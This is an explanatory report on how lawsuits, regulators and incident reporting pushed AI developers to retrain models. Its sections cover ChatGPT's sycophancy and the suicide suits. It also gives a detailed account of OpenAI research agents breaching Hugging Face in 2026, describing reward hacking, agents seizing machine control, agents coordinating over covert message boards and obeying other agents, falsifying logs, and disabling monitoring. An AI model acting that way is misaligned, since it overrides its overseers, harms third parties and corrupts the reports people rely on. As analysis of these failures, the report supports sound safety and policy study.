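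OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. By August, it said it had changed how it used feedback.

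If OpenAI kept these promises, public complaints changed its rewards, tests and release decisions, which is more than any fine is known to have done in the cases so far. But nobody outside the company checked whether it kept them. Restoring the old version also left another problem in place. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. This problem may draw fewer complaints than annoying flattery does, because someone whose delusions the chatbot is confirming may be satisfied with it.

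### The lawsuits over suicide and self-harm

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died on 11 April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. This was two weeks before the flattering update, so their case concerns GPT-4o's earlier behavior.

The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product under strict liability, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This means they don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they do have to show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or otherwise defective, and that the defect caused the harm. In November 2025, OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Causation will be hard to settle in many of these cases, because people who confide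 in a chatbot about suicide may already have been at risk.

Seven more suits followed in November. In a filing published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the plaintiffs object to design choices including human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to keep conversations going, and a memory that stores intimate details. OpenAI could change most of these only by altering the model's training or the product built around it. A defective-design claim therefore identifies what to fix more directly than an ordinary fine does.

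Lawsuits also help detect harm in private conversations, because a family can find the user's own copy, as the Raines did. Damages can grow with the number of people harmed, without a cap tied to the company's turnover.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on children and how they made money from users' engagement. The orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. In October California adopted a law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and to send users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

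### What OpenAI changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it conceded that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A week later, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which included a 120-day plan.

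| Date | Change | Layer | Sign of earlier planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Reminders to take a break in long sessions | Product features | Released before the Raine suit |
| September 2025 | Some sensitive messages go to a more careful model | Choice of model | The routing system existed, but OpenAI announced this use after the suit |
| September 2025 | Parental controls | Access rules | OpenAI says work began earlier in 2025 |
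| 3 October 2025 | Retrained default model | Later training | OpenAI described work on distress on 4 August |
| From late 2025 | Age prediction | Access rules | No announcement before the suit |

Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, and turn off voice and image tools. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that parents may receive alerts about high-risk chats but cannot read full transcripts. These controls work only if a family sets them up. Age prediction is meant to cover teenagers whose families have not done so. Under the plan OpenAI (2025) described, ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if so, switches to a more protected version.

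More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the more extensive October update, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. OpenAI turned their advice into detailed guides to good and bad responses, and used these to train and test the model. This work defined the failures to correct, whereas Chen and colleagues' cheap training runs began with failures that somebody had already defined.

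### How OpenAI measured the update

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results from real conversations, clinicians and automated tests. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully follow the company's guides.

| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
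| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard cases, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that passed hard automated tests | Previous GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The automated results are the most impressive but the least reliable. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), AI models did the grading, and the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. That choice of cases made the old model look worse than it was in everyday use. OpenAI also wrote the guides, trained the model to follow them and scored it against them, so a high score could be partly due to the model learning the guides' preferred phrasing.

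The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found a smaller improvement. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update removed 65% of the rest, the total reduction from GPT-4o should have been about 74%, but the clinicians found a 39% reduction for psychosis and related conditions. Their cases were unusually hard, which may explain the gap. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could have satisfied all of them.

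The figures from real use matter most to the public, but they are estimates of very rare events. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about a million of the 700 million weekly users it reported in August 2025. The company warns that small errors in detecting such conversations can change the results considerably.

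The retraining only slightly worsened results on a test of short factual questions, where the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and the share of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. These tests help detect whether a later model has got worse in those areas, and they could stay in use after attention to the lawsuits fades. However, OpenAI chose the tests itself, and no court or regulator has published a check of the results.

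### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced its first wrongful death suit in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI did. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. It cited recent news reports and questions from regulators.

The ban was a more drastic step than parental controls, because the company gave up a whole group of users for its main product. But it was a shallower fix than retraining, because it works only as well as the age check behind it and leaves the model unchanged for adults. Several of the people in the ChatGPT lawsuits were adults, and a similar ban at OpenAI would not have protected them.

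The timing of Character.AI's ban is even harder to interpret than OpenAI's. A federal judge let the first case against Character.AI go ahead in May 2025. The Federal Trade Commission's demand and California's law came in the two months before the ban, and US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the company announced it. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with several families, which spared the families a trial but meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbot was defective.

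### The suits at the end of 2026

In February 2026 a California judge approved joint handling of twelve suits against OpenAI. The company supported this, but the Raines, who had the oldest case, opposed it. The order paused all twelve suits until a trial judge was assigned and blocked new motions to force disclosure of evidence. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings, but the Raines had to wait for newer cases to reach the same stage as theirs.

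By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, describes the joint proceeding as concerning the design and release of GPT-4o, the older model, so the growth does not show that the October retraining failed.

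A separate federal lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause the case.

States have sued OpenAI too. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. They also object to how the model behaves, alleging that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent.

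No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a defective product or ordered OpenAI to retrain it. So far the lawsuits have influenced OpenAI through legal costs, publicity and the prospect of losing. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because initial filings often omit relevant circumstances.

A California rule may strengthen that influence in court. American courts usually bar plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof that the original product was unsafe, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that this protection does not apply to strict liability claims. The families could therefore try to use the October update as evidence that a safer ChatGPT was already feasible. This could make a company hesitate to publish its improvements,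 though the court reasoned that a mass producer would be foolish to risk more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place.

### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

Some of this work began before the Raine suit. Three weeks before the suit was filed, OpenAI had already released break reminders, consulted more than 90 doctors and announced that it was building tools to detect distress. Work on the October update may also have begun before the suit, since a new model takes time to prepare and the update arrived less than six weeks after the filing.

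The suit and the news coverage probably affected the schedule. OpenAI had planned to say more about its mental health work after its next major update, but wrote on 26 August that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to speak sooner. Parental controls are the change OpenAI is most likely to have hurried. The company did not mention them on 4 August, promised them "soon" on the day of the suit, and said a week later that it would deliver them within a month. It says it had begun work on family features earlier in the year, but only its internal records could confirm this.

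Even the earlier work may have been partly a response to legal risk. The first Character.AI suit was already ten months old, and in June 2025 The New York Times had described people who became delusional during conversations with ChatGPT, so OpenAI's lawyers could have expected similar suits against the company. But its staff also had other reasons to act, including concern for users and embarrassment over ChatGPT's flattery in April. All of these reasons would have led to similar changes at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much each one mattered. Internal planning documents might make this clearer if the families obtain them and a case reaches trial.

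### The pull of engagement

A developer that wants people to keep using its chatbot has a commercial reason to make it agreeable. In an August post, OpenAI says that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI cannot tell from return visits alone whether people come back because the chatbot is useful or because they depend on it.

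Public complaints can also push developers towards the more agreeable model. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because many users were upset at losing it. In September, some users objected when ChatGPT began moving emotional conversations to other models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged their "strong reactions" in a post recorded by Willison (2025). In mid-October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT that would have more of what people had liked about GPT-4o and could act like a friend if the user wished. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, almost six months after the Raines sued over it.

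The lawsuits represent people whom this market feedback leaves out. Someone who has died cannot cancel a subscription, and a user who is delusional may rate the chatbot highly. A damages award would make the company pay for harms that otherwise appear in its data as engagement.

Safer replies do not always put users off. In 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that only become clear over time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers produced with and without the summaries. Safety and commercial interests conflict more over warmth and flattery, which many users notice and some will pay for.

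## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, research models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published far more about the training behind this failure than about its reasons for retraining ChatGPT in 2025, which are mostly in documents that the public cannot see.

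The models were working as agents, able to use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had set them ExploitGym, a test of 898 cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

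### What the training rewarded

OpenAI trained the main research model in May and June with reinforcement learning. After the incident, it used automated monitors to search millions of past attempts by its models, including the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked (their chains of thought). It found that training had rewarded several of the habits that appeared in July.

One habit was cheating on training tasks. An agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it into its answer and earned a high score. The reward made similar cheating more likely. In its longer technical report, OpenAI writes that this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The company had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had noticed, but new ones kept appearing as the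 tasks became more complex. It also struggled to define cheating, because developers often want clever shortcuts.

Training also rewarded agents for probing the computer systems around them. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social network, but the page had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Probing became more common during one training run, especially when the tools an agent expected were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but at its scale it cannot ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

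These findings are good evidence that OpenAI rewarded the wrong behaviour, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the incident. OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed". In the goblin case, the company could compare answers with and without the Nerdy personality. The equivalent test here would be to train a second model without the faulty rewards and see whether it behaved better. That would be expensive, and OpenAI does not appear to have done it.

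### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on any task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their environment and join the other agents. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate because an agent stops working once it solves its task.

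A simple scoring rule can teach this persistence. Suppose a task scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An agent that says it can't do the task gets 0, while one that tries a forbidden method with a 5% chance of success gets 0.05 on average, so training favours the forbidden method. If the developer gives 0.3 to an agent that reports that a task is impossible, stopping scores higher than trying the forbidden method.

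But to reward agents for stopping, the developer first has to find the impossible tasks, which is harder than changing a number in the scoring rule. If the grader gives 0.3 for any report of a broken task, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task can earn more by reporting it as broken than by attempting it honestly. OpenAI had not meant to include impossible tasks in training, and it identified some of them only when it investigated what the agents had done.

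### Habits from training agents to work together

OpenAI trains its models to divide work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. The agents in July had separate tasks and no access to this tool, but they improvised a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

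OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorised communication developed from their training on teamwork. A model rewarded for cooperating through the official tool may learn to cooperate wherever it can. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note for its own later use, another agent found it, and agents then began to share information. Over one training run, the total amount of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

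The agents also took instructions from one another. One wrote that it should not harm Hugging Face's real systems and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to join, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Some of the model's earlier safety training had evidently survived, but a message from an unfamiliar agent could override it.

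### Warning signs in May and June

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

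The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

The missed warnings affected training as well as security. OpenAI trained the main research model while agents had the unauthorised message board and internet access. Stopping the training in late May would have given the model fewer chances to earn rewards by using the board and the internet. People at OpenAI had detected the problem, but the information did not reach anyone who was ready to halt the work.

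OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident. Also, the alert on 27 June did reach responders, but they let the run continue. A new rule addresses that mistake more directly. Responders to a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

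### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. It then deactivated and encrypted the main research model, so that even its researchers could not use it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its findings on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

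| Change | What it affects | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the main research model | Whole model | Done |
| Pause in reinforcement learning | Later training | Done, with some work resuming |
| Test for attacks on systems outside the task | Evaluation | Built, with preliminary results |
| Monitoring of chains of thought | Training and evaluation | Required for the most capable models that use tools, with coverage still growing |
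| Rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely | Later training | Expansion under way |
| Training environments about unauthorised instructions and staying within a task | Later training | In development |
| More alignment data early in training | Pretraining | Expansion under way |
| Thresholds for intervening in a training run | Training decisions | Announced, without published trigger levels |

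Most of the completed changes stopped or monitored the models, while most of those meant to improve the models' behaviour were unfinished. The technical report's headings obscure this difference, because OpenAI labelled its security, monitoring and incident response measures "Changes made" although many are still in development. It did not use that label for training. OpenAI also acknowledged that many of its alignment methods were in development well before the incident, so the incident seems mainly to have extended and accelerated existing work.

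Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, said of the underlying problem, "It's not something you can solve overnight" (NASCUS, *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

The planned changes match the causes OpenAI identified. The expanded graders assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, so an agent that copied a hidden answer should no longer get full marks. New training environments are meant to teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions when they find a password or when another agent tries to persuade them otherwise.

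The deepest change is to the data used early in training. OpenAI is adding material on the dangers of unauthorised access and destructive actions, and tightening its filters on model-written text that could pass bad habits to a new model. *Alignment Pretraining* reports experiments in which extra text about well-behaved AI greatly reduced misaligned behaviour, so there is reason to expect some benefit. But no one can measure that benefit until a model has gone through the new pretraining.

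OpenAI also plans to set severity thresholds for deciding whether to contain bad behaviour during reinforcement learning immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. The late-May observation would have been an obvious case for applying them. OpenAI does not appear to have published the thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows them or whether they are strict enough.

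### The regression test

The new test, which OpenAI can repeat on later models, counts how often a model compromises systems outside its task while it works on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the company gave a model the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. (OpenAI attributes this result to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to that of Codex in another.)

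That is a very large improvement for a change that left the model's weights the same. However, OpenAI had deliberately left out the product safeguards in July to measure what the models could do, and companies will always need to run some tests without them. To find out whether training has changed the model itself, OpenAI would have to compare old and new models without the protective instructions.

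OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison. In August it wrote that it was already incorporating many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models, but it gave no scores for them. Its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the plans, but neither provides the kind of outside check on results that a regulator could demand.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Agents could therefore interfere with the monitoring OpenAI was relying on while it worked on slower fixes. This does not establish that the new training failed, because OpenAI may have trained those agents before making the changes.

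### What METR and Redwood could investigate

OpenAI invited in METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

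OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they reviewed came from its last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes how narrow this period was. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the account of the training causes comes from OpenAI alone.

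The investigators could not run the main research model either, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. This precaution was sensible, but it ruled out experiments that might have shown why the model behaved as it did. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that took some time to catch. The agents under investigation had falsified entries in at least 7% of the records, although all the examples the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

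OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack on Hugging Face, but an outside team, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

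OpenAI describes the same reasoning, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, but the emphasis affects which remedy makes sense. Hiding the answers better would stop an agent that is looking for them, but an agent that is trying to satisfy the scorer might respond to stricter checks by falsifying its records, as some of these agents tried to do.

Critics objected to OpenAI's control over the investigation. The company could remove any non-public information from the published text and suggested other edits. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could also refuse access next time. An opinion piece summarised in OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

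The commenter is right that OpenAI had leverage. The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. But they state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they published findings that were unflattering to the company. The agreed scope limited them more than the redactions did, because even with complete editorial freedom they still could not have examined the training.

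The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. That would be closer to how the NTSB investigates air crashes. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

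### The response of governments

California already required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public instead learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

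Other states used their general consumer protection powers. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states. Their letter also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

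California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He then sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it deceived the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

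On 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but the Commission was discussing a separate episode in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. The Commission does not seem to have said publicly whether OpenAI also filed a formal report on the Hugging Face incident.

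The AI Office had documents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily and some from Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. It judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

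By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case would have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have doubts. The main model in this case was never meant for sale. If the exemption covers such models completely, the AI Office can do little while a developer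 is choosing the rewards used to train them.

### Why OpenAI acted

No law forced OpenAI to take its first steps. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, before the states wrote their letter and before the AI Office had enforcement powers. Legal pressure could have influenced its later steps, since the states had demanded a halt to the testing more than three weeks before OpenAI published its plans. But no authority is known to have asked OpenAI to use different rewards or new pretraining data.

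Commercial risk was probably part of the reason. Businesses will not want agents that break into other companies, and OpenAI trains its products with many of the same methods as its research models. The agents had also caused an outage and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which a company has good reason to fix even if no customer or regulator hears about it. But the safeguards in OpenAI's products already reduced the behaviour greatly, and pausing training delayed future products.

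OpenAI emphasises fear of the models, calling the incident a "warning shot" and writing that today's models could escape human control. This description also suits the company, because it presents OpenAI's models as exceptionally capable and the problem as shared by the whole industry. Still, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run, which is more convincing evidence of concern than its written statements.

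Publicity best explains the timing of OpenAI's response. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board, and they let the test continue. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day, when staying silent for long would have been difficult. But the harm was also much more serious by then, and senior leaders may not have known about the June alert, so their earlier inaction does not prove that they were unconcerned about the models' behaviour.

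Publicity is a weaker explanation for what OpenAI did in response. OpenAI could have satisfied many outsiders by repairing its security and apologising. But it also traced the behaviour to its training rewards, a cause nobody outside the company could have found, and began to change those rewards. It most likely did so because it doubted it could safely run more capable models trained in the same way.

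So far, the law has mainly led to disclosures. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the case goes ahead, the state could seek the records of those incidents and the test results for later models.

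## Incident databases and reporting laws for AI

California officials decided that the state's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face incident, so most of the details the public learned were ones OpenAI chose to publish. Better reporting systems would give companies less choice about what to disclose. Existing systems range from public collections of news stories to laws backed by fines. A report can change how a developer trains its models only if the people in charge of training learn something from it or an authority makes them act on it.

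### Databases built from news stories

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research groups, launched the AI Incident Database in 2020. Anyone can submit a public account of harm caused by an AI system, and editors group together accounts of the same event. By 2024 the database held more than 2,000 reports covering far fewer incidents, since a dramatic failure can prompt dozens of articles.

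The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated AI incident monitor. Software collects news articles and sorts them into events. It labels events that caused harm "incidents" and those that plausibly could "hazards", and gives a reason for each label.

The number of entries in an incident database can overstate the number of harmful events. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's most capable models because it feared that hackers would misuse them. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classifies the order as a hazard. A second entry, OECD's *US Government Orders Shutdown of Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), appears to cover the same episode, and it includes an article about Anthropic's sales that the OECD labels as neither an incident nor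 a hazard. A count of entries would include this one government decision twice, although no model had yet harmed anybody.

The few independent databases rely mainly on press coverage, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. They therefore contain the failures that journalists hear about and find interesting. A mistake by ChatGPT makes news more easily than the same mistake by an obscure hiring program, and a failure inside a laboratory may never become public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September only because The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. As with medical reports, one can't tell from the number of entries how often a system fails.

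It is hard to tell whether an incident database led a developer to fix a fault, because the entry usually follows a news story, and the developer has normally already seen the story, the complaints behind it or both. A database could have more influence later, if engineers used old entries to write tests for new models. But the news stories behind these entries rarely include the exact prompts, the model version or the record of what the model did, which engineers need to reproduce a failure.

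### Sharing failures between companies

Developers have those details and could share them with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing agreement among leading firms, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much the firms have used it, and many ordinary failures of AI agents would not obviously fit these categories.

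A broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a proposal. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced it on 4 August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the draft principles. Members would report security incidents and near misses confidentially, notify anyone affected promptly, and study the causes together. They would review the model itself as well as its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators. No single company could control the findings.

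Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published." He also points out that, unlike an ordinary software flaw, a behavioural failure has no patch that a company can send to everyone else.

SAFE might publish reusable tests, which would come closest to filling that gap. Chen and colleagues found that training out a failure can require few resources once someone has defined and measured it. With a shared test, a developer could check its own model for a failure seen only in a competitor's model and correct it in training before anyone was harmed.

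A company that reports a failure risks embarrassment while its competitors get much of the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. NASA's aviation reporting system overcomes this partly because the regulator promises pilots leniency. SAFE could promise its members confidentiality but not immunity, and it would have to respect existing legal duties, so a court might still demand a member's report. It also couldn't force a member to retrain a model.

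### What the laws require

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that some incidents fall under older laws. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to tell the public if no data leaked and no customers were harmed.

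States and the EU have written rules specifically for AI, and three federal agencies have added voluntary ones.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Cause or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for several other harms | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Report must cover possible corrective measures |
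| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, narrowly defined | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Neither required |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | In New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Neither required |
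| US federal practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | None | Root-cause analysis and stronger controls, both voluntary |

California's law has covered so few incidents because it defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. It lists four kinds, three of which involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. According to Fischer and Presta, no agent that has broken out so far has clearly met this definition. New York and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but a shorter deadline doesn't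 require developers to report events that the definition leaves out.

Even when the law applies, the developer only has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a short statement and say whether it involved internal use. An engineer could not build a test from so little information. The maximum fine for a violation equals about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

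The EU law goes further by letting the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, the Commission can also fine a provider that refuses these measures or supplies incomplete information. In principle, the EU could therefore respond to an incident report with an order that affects training. The law's weak point is its definition of a serious incident, which may not cover an agent that breaks into a computer without causing any of the listed harms. The Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

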